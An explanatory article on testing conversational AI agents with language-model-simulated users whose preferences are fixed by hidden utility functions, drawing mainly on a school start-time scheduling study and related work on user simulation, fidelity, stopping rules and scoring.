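# Simulated stakeholders with hidden utility functions as test users for conversational AI agents

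## Why agents are tested on users whose preferences are known

A simulated stakeholder is a language model that plays a person with a decision to make, so that researchers can see how well an AI assistant helps that person decide. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models adapted for conversation, and a system like these that can also search, calculate or act on its user's behalf is a conversational agent. The conversational agent being evaluated is called the tested agent. A second model plays the stakeholder, following a prompt, which is a starting text with instructions and background. The prompt gives this model a role, such as a parent with views on when the school day should start, and a numerical rule that defines what the parent prefers. The tested agent never sees this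 rule. The two exchange messages in ordinary language until they reach a decision, and the decision is then scored by that rule.

An assistant has to find out what a person wants before it can help much with a decision, and people rarely give a full account. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, a study of school start times, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) point out that people without a background in optimisation describe their goals loosely and discover some of their requirements only when they see a concrete proposal. Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking questions and showing options. A benchmark that pairs each question with a correct answer cannot measure this process.

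### A flight and two weights

Suppose a traveller cares about the price of a flight and how late it lands, and about nothing else. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes more. For this traveller it can be a weighted sum:

U = 100 − (a × price in dollars) − (b × hours after noon at landing)

The weights a and b represent the user's preferences, and the 100 only keeps the numbers positive. Ann has a = 0.1 and b = 4, so landing an hour earlier is worth $40 to her (4 ÷ 0.1). Ben has a = 0.1 and b = 1, so the same hour is worth $10 to him.

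| Flight | Price | Lands | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $180 | 10 pm | 42 | 72 |
| B | $260 | 5 pm | 54 | 69 |
| C | $480 | 1 pm | 48 | 51 |

Ann and Ben might both open with "something cheap that doesn't get in too late", even though Ann should take flight B and Ben flight A. The agent can't tell them apart from that sentence alone, so it has to ask what an hour is worth to the user, or propose flight A and see how the user responds. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that language models without special training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption would suit Ben but give Ann the worst of the three flights.

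People also describe their preferences incompletely when they have exact weights in front of them. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) gave players weights over eight features of a flight, such as carrier, price and number of stops. The players had to tell a partner, who couldn't see the weights, what to book in their own words. Over 813 games, they sent 2,568 messages. Some were as brief as "anything but american". Even players who tried to describe everything they had been told to want left the trade-offs between features unclear.

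### Three ways to run the test

The cheapest test is a fixed list of requests, each with a reference answer. Anyone can rerun it on a new agent for the price of the computing, and every agent gets the same items. Ann's flight doesn't fit this format, though. If the request states the weights, the agent has nothing left to elicit and the item tests arithmetic, but if it omits them, there is no single right answer to check against.

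*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2023) recounts earlier experiments in which search engines that had outperformed others on fixed test collections brought no improvement once real users worked with them. Drossman and colleagues measured how much conversation changed the results of one school-scheduling agent. It found a best possible timetable for 17% of their simulated stakeholders after a single exchange and for 65% after a full conversation.

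Conversations with real people are the most authentic test of an agent, but also the hardest to repeat. Balog and Zhai explain that recruitment is costly, participants tire, and people who have done a task once do it differently the second time, so each new round needs new people. A company with a live product can compare two versions on its customers, which brings in far more people but gives little control over them, and a bad version may put them off. Decision tasks add another problem. If Ann is a real person, nobody knows her true weights, and she may not know them herself. Researchers can ask whether she is happy with her flight, but they can't tell whether a better one for her was on the list.

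Simulated stakeholders let researchers test an agent in conversation without recruiting people. Drossman and colleagues ran 3,488 conversations for $800 in model fees, about 23 cents each. Another laboratory can reuse the same characters, with the same preference weights, to test a new agent. The conversations won't repeat word for word, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness and each reply depends on what the tested agent has just written. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that agents' success rates moved by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. A usable specification therefore has to name the model as well as the prompt, and a result becomes harder to reproduce once the provider withdraws that model.

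### What the hidden numbers add

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation. It may have only a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, and no utility function. In that case, researchers check whether the exchange went through, or ask a person or another language model to grade the conversation. Model graders have biases. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists self-preference, a grader's tendency to prefer its own output, among the failures reported in earlier research.

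A utility function makes the grader unnecessary. If Ann's conversation ends with flight C, the result is 48, and a computer can search the list and find that the best available result was 54. The normalised score is 48 divided by 54, or 0.89, where 1 is the best possible. The success rate is the share of conversations that score 1.

Known preferences also let researchers measure how well any assistant could have done with the information available. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simplified flight task, in which the simulated user follows a simple rule and holds no conversation. On each of four features (departure time, duration, stops and cost), the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which makes 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the assistant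 recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Because the list of possible users is short, a program can provide the benchmark by keeping a probability for each of them and ruling out those whose preferences don't fit the latest choice.

That program makes the best possible use of the evidence, and after five rounds it picked the right flight 81% of the time. People who played the assistant for 48 of the 624 users reached 47%. The strongest language model tested reached 58%, though newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Without the 81%, a reader couldn't tell whether 58% was poor or close to the limit.

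The score reflects only what the utility function includes. Ann's utility is the same whether the agent asked two questions or twenty, unless the designer adds a penalty for her time. The score also no longer depends on a grader's judgment, but it still depends on the model playing Ann. That model produces her answers, her reaction to flight A and her decision to stop, all of which affect which flight she ends up with.

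### From dialogue simulators to decisions

Simulated users are older than language models. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical one for testing spoken dialogue systems, such as those that book travel by voice. It was a table giving the probability of each possible reply to the system's last action. Because replies depended only on that action, the simulated caller could keep changing its goal or repeating itself. Later designs gave the caller a fixed goal, a list of items such as departure city and preferred airline. Pietquin's version gave each item a priority that determined how readily the caller would drop it, similar to a weight in a utility function.

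In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), Schatzmann, Georgila and Young trained and tested three user simulators on 697 travel-booking dialogues. They wanted a simulator to give replies that a real user might have given and to reproduce the variety of a whole population of users. None of the three reproduced that variety, and simple statistics were enough to distinguish the simulated conversations from the real ones.

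*Leveraging User Simulation to Develop and Evaluate Conversational Information Access Agents* (Bernard, 2024) describes the types of simulator that followed: those that work through an agenda of the user's next actions, those built on neural networks, and most recently those built on language models. Language models made simulators far easier to build. Earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data for training and served only one form of recommendation, according to *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A language model can play a user in almost any domain once given a prompt.

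*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) used hidden weights, as in the flight-booking game, to test language models. Tests of task-oriented dialogue had mostly recorded whether the system accomplished the user's goal. In a decision-oriented dialogue, the reward varies with the quality of the final decision, and the formal definition also subtracts a penalty for every message. The three tasks were matching reviewers to conference papers, planning a visit to three sites in a city, and finding flights that bring two travellers to the same place at about the same time.

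In the city visit, a program draws the user's preferences at random. The player in the user's role sees them only as verbal labels, from strong negative to strong positive, because people can't put absolute numbers on their wishes. The assistant has the database of sites but is not given the preferences. Whenever the assistant proposes an itinerary, the software shows the score only to the user. The reasoning is that real people know how they feel about a plan once they see it, even if they could not have described what they wanted beforehand.

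The final score runs from 0 for the worst possible itinerary to 1 for the best. On that scale, Ann's flight C would score (48 − 42) ÷ (54 − 42) = 0.5, whereas dividing its utility by the best utility gave 0.89. The success rate is the same with either method, but average scores can't be compared between studies that scale differently.

Lin and colleagues first had people play both the user and the assistant. The 409 conversations took a median of 8 minutes 19 seconds, and the pairs reached about 90% of the maximum score on the reviewer and city tasks and close to 100% on the flight task. At that pace, the 3,488 school-scheduling conversations would have taken each side about 480 hours. Then 13 participants held 77 conversations with GPT-3 as the assistant. Scores were lower, conversations were longer, and the participants found the experience frustrating. The researchers then tried self-play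 as a cheaper substitute, with a language model also playing the user. Scores fell further and conversations grew longer still.

GPT-3 is many generations old and its scores are outdated, but the drop from human partners to self-play still matters because the assistant was the same model in both. Lin and colleagues suggest that people had been making up for its failures, for instance by volunteering relevant information. If so, a score from a conversation between two models depends on both of them, and a low score may be partly due to the model playing the user.

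Newer tests keep this setup but control more tightly what the simulated user reveals. In *UserBench* (2025), a simulated traveller reveals preferences gradually and indirectly. In *AcCoRD* (2026), simulated shoppers and travellers withhold certain preferences until the agent asks directly, show flexibility only after the agent signals difficulty, and never disclose the number that measures their satisfaction.

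### Two kinds of fidelity

Whether to trust such a test depends on two separate properties of the simulator. The first is fidelity to the specification, or how closely its words and choices follow the preferences and rules in its prompt. The second is fidelity to people, or how closely it behaves like the human users it stands in for.

A simulator can be realistic without following its specification, and the reverse. Suppose the model playing Ann thanks the agent for flight A and ends the conversation. This may be realistic, since many travellers settle for a mediocre flight, but it breaks the specification, and the agent's score of 0.78 is then partly due to the simulator's mistake. If the model instead answers every question patiently, accurately and in full, it is faithful to Ann's weights but behaves like few real travellers. The score then reliably measures how the agent does with unusually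 good informants, but doesn't show how it would do with the public.

Researchers can check whether a simulated user followed its prompt by reading the transcript, but they need data from people to check whether it behaves like a real user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human participants and found the simulators so cooperative that agents' success rates rose above the human baseline.

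A simulator's good result on one measure also doesn't guarantee good results on others. Zhou and colleagues scored six simulators on 351 real work sessions. They checked whether each simulator ranked agents in the reference order, whether its users behaved in aggregate like the real ones, and whether each replay kept to the goals, constraints and persona of the person it represented. No simulator led on all three, and the one that ranked agents best was not the one that matched the users most closely. Balog and Zhai had argued that a simulator can be useful without being perfect, because deciding which of two systems is better is a less demanding task than estimating how much good either would do.

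The two kinds of fidelity can conflict. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that people often construct their preferences as they go, and a real Ann might decide halfway through the conversation that 10 pm is fine after all. A simulator that copied this change would be more lifelike, but the fixed weights that make the test scorable would no longer describe what she wants.

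## How a simulated stakeholder is built

Drossman and colleagues resolve that conflict by keeping the weights fixed throughout the conversation, even though a stakeholder may sound undecided. They released their prompts, utility functions and conversations with the paper in April 2026, so readers can follow one character from the formula to the score and check the arithmetic.

### Ten schools and three start times

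The task is a small version of a real one. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that in 2021 the San Francisco Unified School District used an interactive optimisation system to change the hours of all 133 of its schools, and that it now saves more than $5 million a year on transport. Officials explored thousands of near-optimal timetables and weighed transport costs against families' wishes and the disruption to routines, according to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a news release from INFORMS, a professional association for operations research.

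Drossman and colleagues keep ten of the schools. Each must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible timetables, few enough for a computer to check them all. Two figures describe what a timetable does to the district:

- The peak load is the largest number of students who start at the same time, counting only those who rely on the district's transport. It stands in for the number of buses the district has to run.
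- The average change is the mean number of minutes by which the ten start times move. It stands in for disruption to families and staff.

The conversation starts from a proposed timetable with a peak load of 2,565 students and an average change of 8.5 minutes. That is the smallest average change possible, because the timetable puts every school in a slot as close as possible to its current start time.

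### One parent's utility function

Each stakeholder cares about the start time of one school and about the two district-wide figures. The utility of a timetable s is

U(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + w₃f₃(s)

where the three weights are at least 0 and add up to 1.

- f₁ depends on the stakeholder's own school. For someone who wants an early start it is 1 at 7:50, 0.5 at 8:40 and 0 at 9:30. For someone who wants a late start the order is reversed.
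- f₂ is 1 if the peak load is no higher than the stakeholder's limit L, and 0 otherwise.
- f₃ is 1 if the average change is no higher than the stakeholder's limit R, and 0 otherwise.

The paper's sample prompt is for a parent at Ortega, a pre-kindergarten that now starts at 9:20. This parent wants an early start (w₁ = 0.252), a peak load of at most 2,500 students (w₂ = 0.332) and an average change of at most 11.5 minutes (w₃ = 0.416). The table applies these numbers to five of the 59,049 timetables. Balboa and Galileo are the two largest schools in the task, and Lick is a middle school.

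| Timetable | Ortega starts | Average change | Peak load | Utility | Normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening proposal | 9:30 | 8.5 min | 2,565 | 0.416 | 0.56 |
| Opening proposal with Ortega earlier | 8:40 | 11.5 min | 2,565 | 0.542 | 0.72 |
| Balboa and Galileo swapped, Ortega earliest | 7:50 | 19.5 min | 2,453 | 0.584 | 0.78 |
| Balboa and Galileo swapped | 9:30 | 11.5 min | 2,453 | 0.748 | 1 |
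| Balboa and Galileo swapped, Lick at 9:30 | 9:30 | 16.5 min | 1,987 | 0.332 | 0.44 |

No schedule can satisfy all of this parent's preferences. Moving Ortega's start from 9:20 to 7:50 adds 9 minutes to the average change across the ten schools, and the other nine schools add at least 7.5 more. The total is at least 16.5 minutes, which exceeds the 11.5-minute limit. An 8:40 start just meets the limit but leaves no room for the moves that would reduce the peak load.

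This parent gets the highest utility, 0.416 + 0.332 = 0.748, by giving up the early start and meeting both limits. Only one timetable does this. It differs from the opening proposal only in moving Balboa from 8:40 to 7:50 and Galileo from 7:50 to 8:40. It gives Ortega the latest available start, although the parent's main stated wish is for Ortega to start as early as possible.

### Why limits and not smooth trade-offs

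The optimisation model behind the task adds up the weighted peak load and the weighted average change, so each student fewer at the peak makes a small difference. Drossman and colleagues gave the stakeholders limits instead, because they wanted to model people who think in terms of acceptable cost and acceptable disruption and have no exact rate for trading one for the other. They also wanted a model simple enough to interpret.

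The drawback is that the stakeholder's preferences are rather jumpy. Because f₁ has three possible values and f₂ and f₃ have two each, a stakeholder's utility can take at most 12 values across 59,049 timetables. For the Ortega parent, cutting the peak load from 2,565 to 2,501 adds no utility, but cutting it by one more student, to 2,500, adds 0.332. It seems unlikely that anyone's preferences about school buses work this way.

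But limits can also express wishes that a weighted sum can't. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) defines a solution as efficient if nothing can improve it on one objective without making it worse on another. The outcomes of all the efficient solutions form the Pareto frontier. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) explains that when the options are separate items, such as timetables, rather than a continuous range, some efficient solutions don't score highest under any weights.

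The Ortega parent's best timetable, the swap, is one of these. It is one of three timetables in the table that start Ortega at 9:30. Compared with the opening proposal, the swap adds 3 minutes of average change and has 112 fewer students at the peak. Moving Lick as well would add 5 more minutes and remove another 466 students from the peak. A stakeholder who valued each minute at a fixed number of students would prefer the swap to the opening proposal only if a minute were worth less than about 37 students, and would prefer it to moving Lick as well only if a minute were worth more than about 93. No fixed rate satisfies both conditions, but limits of 2,500 students and 11.5 minutes are enough to single out the swap.

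Weighted sums can miss far more than one timetable. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) proves that, for one artificial problem with k + 1 points on its Pareto frontier, weighted sums reach at most three of those points if each weighting yields one solution, however many weightings one tries.

The shape of the hidden utility function affects which failures a test can detect. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tests an assistant that turns plain-language requests into settings for an optimiser. Half of the experiments give the simulated decision-maker a linear value function, or weighted sum. This decision-maker never wants a solution that weighted sums miss, so these experiments can't expose the limits of an assistant that can only adjust weights. The other half use a smooth curve that penalises large shortfalls more heavily than small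 ones. An agent tested with the Ortega parent has to set a limit of its own or fix the times of particular schools, because adjusting the weights on the two district figures won't produce the right timetable.

### What the prompt contains

In the main experiments, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, plays the stakeholder. Its prompt begins by stating that the model is part of a team evaluating a new assistant and must stay in character throughout. Unlike a parent writing to the school district, the model is therefore told that it is taking part in a test. The prompt then gives the background that everyone in the district is supposed to have: the three slots, the two district-wide figures, and a list of the ten schools with their current and proposed times.

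The prompt then gives the character one of four roles (parent, principal, administrator or transportation coordinator) and describes its preferences in a short passage. The Ortega parent, for example, wants the school to start as early as possible, is conscious of transport costs and of changes for other schools, and may accept a later start if the rest of the district would suffer badly. The role gives the model something to talk about. If a principal and a parent want the same later start, the principal might mention after-school programmes and the parent might mention hectic mornings.

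Drossman and colleagues assign the roles at random, so a transportation coordinator can have a low weight on transport. This keeps the tested agent from guessing the preferences from the job title. However, the patterns that the model playing the stakeholder has learned about how such a person talks can conflict with the weights it has to follow.

The next part sets one of two styles for communicating the same preferences. Vague stakeholders avoid numbers and firm requests, and might ask for something "on the later side". Precise stakeholders name targets, such as a student load below 2,100.

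The private part comes next, starting with a table of the utility of each outcome. For the Ortega parent, the table lists 0.252 for a 7:50 start, 0.126 for 8:40, 0 for 9:30, and the values of meeting the two limits. The maximum utility, 0.748, appears below the table, with a reminder that reaching it may mean giving up one or more wishes. The model must not share, mention or imply any of this, or use the words "model", "preferences", "objectives", "utility" and "solution".

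The ban on implying anything is impossible to obey literally. A parent who says the peak still feels too high implies that a limit exists, and the tested agent needs such hints to make any progress. The ban is even harder to interpret for precise stakeholders, because a target like 2,100 students may be the private limit itself. The workable reading is that a precise stakeholder may state a limit but never a weight or a utility. Anyone who wants to count leaks has to decide how to read the ban first.

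The sample prompt could also mislead the model because its table and formula disagree. The table awards 0.416 for an average change of "less than" 11.5 minutes, but the formula also accepts exactly 11.5. The parent's best timetable has an average change of exactly 11.5 minutes, so a model that followed the table's wording would wrongly reject it.

A model could use the stated maximum to infer which requests can be met. The values of the two limits are the only entries in the table that add up to 0.748, so a model that worked this out before its first message would know that the early start would have to be given up. It could then ask for both limits and never mention Ortega. Real parents learn what is possible by seeing proposals, and the prompt relies on the model not to work it out beforehand.

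### Three ways to supply the utility

The stakeholder also has a utility-check tool that takes the start times of all ten schools and evaluates them under the stakeholder's own utility function, but doesn't search for better timetables. The prompt requires the stakeholder to call the tool for every complete new timetable. If the tested agent shows only part of a timetable, the stakeholder has to ask for the rest. Because the tool works from the start times, the tested agent can't distort the result by misreporting the average change.

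Drossman and colleagues built the simulated stakeholder in two forms. The yes/no form reports only whether the timetable reaches the maximum utility. The detailed form reports the timetable's utility, the maximum utility, and which of the stakeholder's wishes the timetable meets, sometimes with a suggestion such as bringing the load below 1,950. The first form represents people who can only tell whether they are satisfied, and the second represents people who can say what is wrong.

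A stakeholder with the yes/no form still has the private table in its prompt and can see the proposed timetable, so it could calculate everything that the detailed form reports. Drossman and colleagues acknowledge this, but observed that stakeholders behaved differently under the two forms. The yes/no condition may therefore partly measure how reliably GPT-4.1 does arithmetic during a conversation, as well as how an agent copes with someone who can't explain their dissatisfaction.

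In an appendix they compare three ways to give a stakeholder its utility function:

| Method | Advantage | Weakness they name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe it in words | Easiest to write | Open to interpretation, so models may apply it differently and add variation to the results |
| Put the formula in the prompt | The model always has the exact preferences at hand | The stakeholder may give them away unless the prompt is carefully engineered |
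| Provide a tool that evaluates a proposal | Most controlled | Too many calls make the conversation unnatural, and exact feedback may leave the tested agent less to infer |

They suggest that combining methods may work best, for example a description in words plus the tool. The sample prompt uses all three methods, since it also contains the full table. This makes the stakeholder's reactions more consistent, but it reintroduces the risk of leaks that using the tool alone would avoid.

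It also fits poorly with one of their aims, to imitate people who may not know their own preferences at the outset. The Ortega parent knows from the start exactly what each outcome is worth. The conversation can reveal only which outcomes are possible together, which is part of making a decision but not the same as finding out what one wants.

Ceyhan's design is closer to the second. The simulated decision-maker never sees its value function, either as a formula or as a table, so it can't leak the formula. It knows which direction is better on each objective, but it learns how much it likes a solution only when a tool returns a number. It is prompted to explore widely first and then concentrate on the regions that scored well. But its early requests are experiments and don't express preferences, so it has little to tell an agent that starts by asking what matters to it.

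### When the stakeholder may stop

Someone also has to decide when the conversation is over. Drossman and colleagues discuss three rules.

Under behavioural stopping, the stakeholder is prompted to continue until it is convinced that nothing better exists. The stopping point depends on the model's judgement, so the standard for stopping varies between stakeholders, which makes the evaluation less stable.

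Under threshold stopping, the stakeholder is given the highest utility it can reach, but not a timetable that achieves it, and ends the conversation once a timetable matches that number. This holds all stakeholders to the same standard, but no real parent knows their maximum utility. The researchers also found that stakeholders given their maximum still often ended the conversation before reaching it, especially when the tested agent was performing poorly.

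Under oracle stopping, the stakeholder ends the conversation only when the tool indicates that no improvement is possible. The appendix lists no separate weakness for this rule, but a tool that can confirm which of 59,049 timetables is best is just as unrealistic as a known maximum.

The sample prompt combines the known maximum with the tool. Under its rules, the Ortega parent may not finish below 0.748, even if the agent calls its proposal "balanced" or "ideal". The software ends every conversation after 20 stakeholder messages at the latest. The paper also lists another ending, in which the stakeholder is satisfied with less or sees no way forward, and describes it as behaviour that emerges from the prompt. This breaks the rule as the prompt words it, but about a third of the conversations with the best-performing of the four agent designs ended this way.

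Real people often break this rule by stopping once they find something good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The simulated stakeholders satisfice on load and disruption, where anything under the limit is equally good, but under the ending rule they cannot settle for a total that is merely good. Ceyhan warns that people may stop at a satisfactory solution, and that their preferences may be incomplete or change as they learn. The value functions in *ParetoChat* are therefore meant as measuring devices, not full descriptions of a person.

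The choice of rule can change the score of the system under test. In one of Ceyhan's experiments, a simulated decision-maker picking items for a knapsack with three competing objectives found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs. When Ceyhan changed one instruction in its prompt to require at least 15 iterations, it found the best solution in 9 of 30. With four objectives, the same change raised the count from 5 to 7. The assistant was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the simulated user's greater persistence.

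### Working backwards to 109 sets of preferences

Drossman and colleagues decided against drawing the weights at random to create a varied population, because very different utility functions can have the same best timetable. In the smooth model, for example, suppose two people have no view on any particular school. One would accept 80 more students at the peak to save a minute of average change, and the other would accept 800. Their weights differ by a factor of ten, but both want the opening proposal, as does everyone who would accept more than about 72. Testing an agent with a hundred such people would therefore reveal little more than testing it with one.

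So the researchers started from the timetables and looked for preferences to fit:

1. They fixed one school at one of its three start times and traced the Pareto frontier between peak load and average change for the rest of the district. Repeating this for the other start times gave about 20 distinct efficient timetables per school.
2. For each stakeholder attached to that school, they chose at random whether the person wants an earlier or a later start.
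3. For each efficient timetable, they tried pairs of limits L and R, beginning with the strictest, and drew up to 10,000 random sets of weights for each pair.
4. They kept the first combination that made this timetable the single best one for the stakeholder. If no combination did, they dropped the timetable.

This procedure produced 109 utility functions. The Ortega parent's conflict arises because step 2 chooses between early and late without considering where the target timetable puts the school. The target put Ortega at 9:30 but the draw was "early", so the search had to find limits and weights that outweighed the parent's own wish. Such characters are useful for testing because an agent that simply grants their first request will fail.

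The method guarantees different best timetables only among stakeholders attached to the same school, and the lists for different schools overlap. The opening proposal is already the best timetable for 8.3% of the stakeholders, or nine of the 109 utility functions, though these stakeholders give different reasons for wanting it.

The 109 simulated stakeholders also do not represent the people of San Francisco. The study of the real timetable change included a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, but the weights here are the first ones the search found. A success rate on this population is an average over a range of efficient timetables, and nobody knows how many actual parents support each one.

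Each of the 109 utility functions appears in four versions, one for each combination of style (vague or precise) and tool (yes/no or detailed feedback), which makes 436 stakeholders. All four versions share the same weights and limits, so a difference in results between vague and precise stakeholders can't come from one group having easier wishes. Each stakeholder talked to eight tested agents, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

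The researchers changed the stakeholder's prompt for one of the eight agent designs, which imitates a general-purpose chatbot that has no information about the school district. With this design, the stakeholder begins by explaining the problem. The chatbot's results therefore depend partly on how well GPT-4.1 explains a scheduling problem while playing a parent.

### Scoring the outcome

As with Ann's flight, the normalised score is the utility reached divided by the stakeholder's maximum, and a score of 1 counts as a success. The maximum varies by stakeholder; it is 0.748 for the Ortega parent and 0.920 for another in the paper.

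An agent that achieves nothing still scores above zero on this scale, because the opening proposal already scores 0.56 for the Ortega parent. By coincidence, 0.56 is also the proposal's average over the whole population, so an agent that averages 0.70 has closed only about a third of the distance from the opening proposal to a perfect score. Drossman and colleagues call the success rate the more direct measure for this reason, though it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a useless conversation.

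The score is defined by the timetable the stakeholder selects, but the results use the best one found at any point in the conversation. Suppose the Ortega parent sees the timetable with a 7:50 start, worth 0.78, then asks for something gentler on the other schools and settles for the 8:40 version, worth 0.72. The conversation still counts as 0.78. This should hardly affect the success rate, since a stakeholder who sees a perfect timetable is supposed to stop there, but it can only raise the average score. An agent also gains from showing more timetables, because an extra proposal can raise its score and never lowers it. The paper reports the number of turns separately and doesn't deduct anything for them.

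*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that plan such things as delivery routes and staff rotas. A person or a simulated operator holds facts that are missing from the records, for example that one driver has to be back by 10:00. The agent may revise a rejected plan up to twice. The paper scores the initial and final plans separately, because the agent makes only the initial plan without feedback. In 22 tasks with an ordinary simulated operator, 48.5% of one agent's initial plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 6.1% of its final plans. Scoring only the best plan would have made this agent look competent, even though it had planned before finding out what it needed to know.

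Scoring only the first proposal would be too harsh for school timetables, because showing someone a draft is a good way to find out what they want. But the timetable the parent accepted could be scored alongside the best one shown. A gap between the two scores would show that the agent proposed a better timetable but didn't lead the parent to choose it.

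## Other ways to fix preferences and put them into words

The model that plays the Ortega parent can consult a utility table and a utility-check tool, but it chooses what to ask for, what to reveal and whether to accept a timetable. In some other designs, a formula determines every choice and the language model only rewords the result. Others set rules for what the model may reveal, or describe a temperament for it to act out.

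### Choices computed outside the language model

Language models that play users often say a series of things that no single real user would say. *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with a simulated film-watcher whose choices come from formulas. Each user and each film has an embedding, a list of 128 numbers learned from 25 million ratings on the MovieLens website. Multiplying a user's list by a film's list, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the film's utility for that user. This is a weighted sum like Ann's, except that the 128 qualities have no names.

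The recommender in ICER can make three moves. It can offer some films, ask which of several films the user prefers, or ask whether the user wants more or less of some quality, such as romance. When it makes an offer, the user's response follows the multinomial logit rule, a standard model of choice in research on travel demand:

P(choose i) = exp(Uᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ / T)

Here Uᵢ is the utility of option i, and the sum runs over every option offered plus "none of these". The temperature T sets how noisy the choices are. Suppose an agent shows Ann all three flights, and turning them all down has a utility of 36 for her.

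| Option | Ann's utility | Probability at T = 6 | Probability at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight B | 54 | 64.4% | 95.0% |
| Flight C | 48 | 23.7% | 4.7% |
| Flight A | 42 | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| None of these | 36 | 3.2% | under 0.1% |

At T = 6, Ann passes over the best flight more than a third of the time, even though the agent has shown it to her. Noise in her choice can only pull the score below that of the best flight shown, so running more conversations doesn't remove the penalty. But the formula gives every probability exactly, so a researcher can calculate the penalty.

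A probit rule covers questions such as whether the user wants something more romantic than *My Best Friend's Wedding*. The simulator compares that film with the user's ideal film, which need not exist:

P("more") = Φ(d / σ)

Here d is how much more romance the ideal film has than the one shown, σ is the noise in the user's judgement, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The user says "more" 50% of the time if d is 0, 84% if d equals σ, and 16% if d equals −σ. A user who rejects an offer can also volunteer a criticism, for which the simulator picks, roughly, the quality on which the offer and the ideal differ most.

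A template turns each response into a plain sentence, such as "No, I want something less romantic." Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, then rewrites the sentence to fit the conversation so far. In the rewritten version, the user still asks for something less romantic but adds that they aren't in the mood for love stories. Ryu and colleagues don't show the model later turns because they found that language models sometimes had users react to things nobody had mentioned yet.

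The language model makes up that added reason, because the prompt calls for a brief rationale but the formula has only 128 unlabeled numbers behind it. In one published conversation, the user picks *Bad Santa*, and the rewrite adds that they enjoy dark comedies, though none of the template sentences mentions dark comedy. The recommender's next line, also rewritten, offers *Sophie's Choice*, a drama. Where the template has the user ask for something "less dynamic", the rewrite has them ask for a less intense dark comedy.

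Invented reasons can also contradict each other. In a sample conversation from the rating form, the user finds the mix of animation and live action in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* too whimsical. Two turns later, the user asks for something more stylised because they enjoy animation's visual expressiveness. Both responses may well fit the same embedding, but an agent that acts on the stated reasons could do worse than one that ignores them.

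Human raters mostly liked the results. Three raters read each of 600 conversations and answered yes or no on eight qualities, including consistency and naturalness. The share of favourable answers ranged from 94.6% to 99.4%. Raters then compared each rewritten conversation with its template version, without being told which was which:

| Quality | Preferred the rewrite | Preferred the template | Saw no difference |
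| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 84.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Consistency of the user's preferences | 67.9% | 8.8% | 23.3% |
| Naturalness | 62.1% | 14.8% | 23.1% |

The consistency result is odd because both versions use the same computed choices. The most likely explanation, though a tentative one, is that the invented reasons make a series of choices look more like one person's.

 The raters also never saw the embedding, so they could judge whether the user sounded coherent but not whether the words matched the preferences.

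Ryu and colleagues tested that match less directly. They gave another model, Gemini Pro, a rough profile of a user and asked which of two films the user would prefer, one from the user's top quarter and one from the bottom quarter. It was right 51.5% of the time without a conversation, 61.3% after seven turns of an ICER conversation, and 56.6% with conversations that two language models had improvised from the same profile. The ICER conversations therefore carry some information about the user's preferences, but not much for seven turns.

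The embeddings give the utility of every film, so the outcome can be scored as exactly as a school timetable. The main loss of realism is that the recommender can make only three moves. No formula covers an open question like "What did you last enjoy?", so testing an agent that talks freely would require another program to translate its messages into those moves. If that program mistranslated a message, the simulated user would correctly answer a question the agent hadn't asked. Ryu and colleagues avoid the problem by using their own recommender to generate a dataset of 100,000 conversations.

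### Rules for what the user may reveal

A language model with more control over the content may sound more natural but leave things out. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports on two simulators with extra training for the role. They avoided the common problem of packing too much into the first messages, but by the end of the conversation they had mentioned only 80% and 68% of the user's goals. Disclosure rules are a compromise in which the model writes its own replies but the rules determine which facts it can include.

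Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, apply such rules in VagueBench, a test made from real requests to a commercial assistant. They strip information out of a complete request and give it to the simulated user to hold back. In their example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 per person and ideally with a private room. The agent sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulated user follows five rules:

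- If a question matches a hidden item in meaning, reveal that item.
- If it matches nothing, deflect with a reply such as "you decide for me".
- Never volunteer an item.
- Reveal each item only once, and answer repeated questions with a reminder.
- If a question matches several items, reveal them all.

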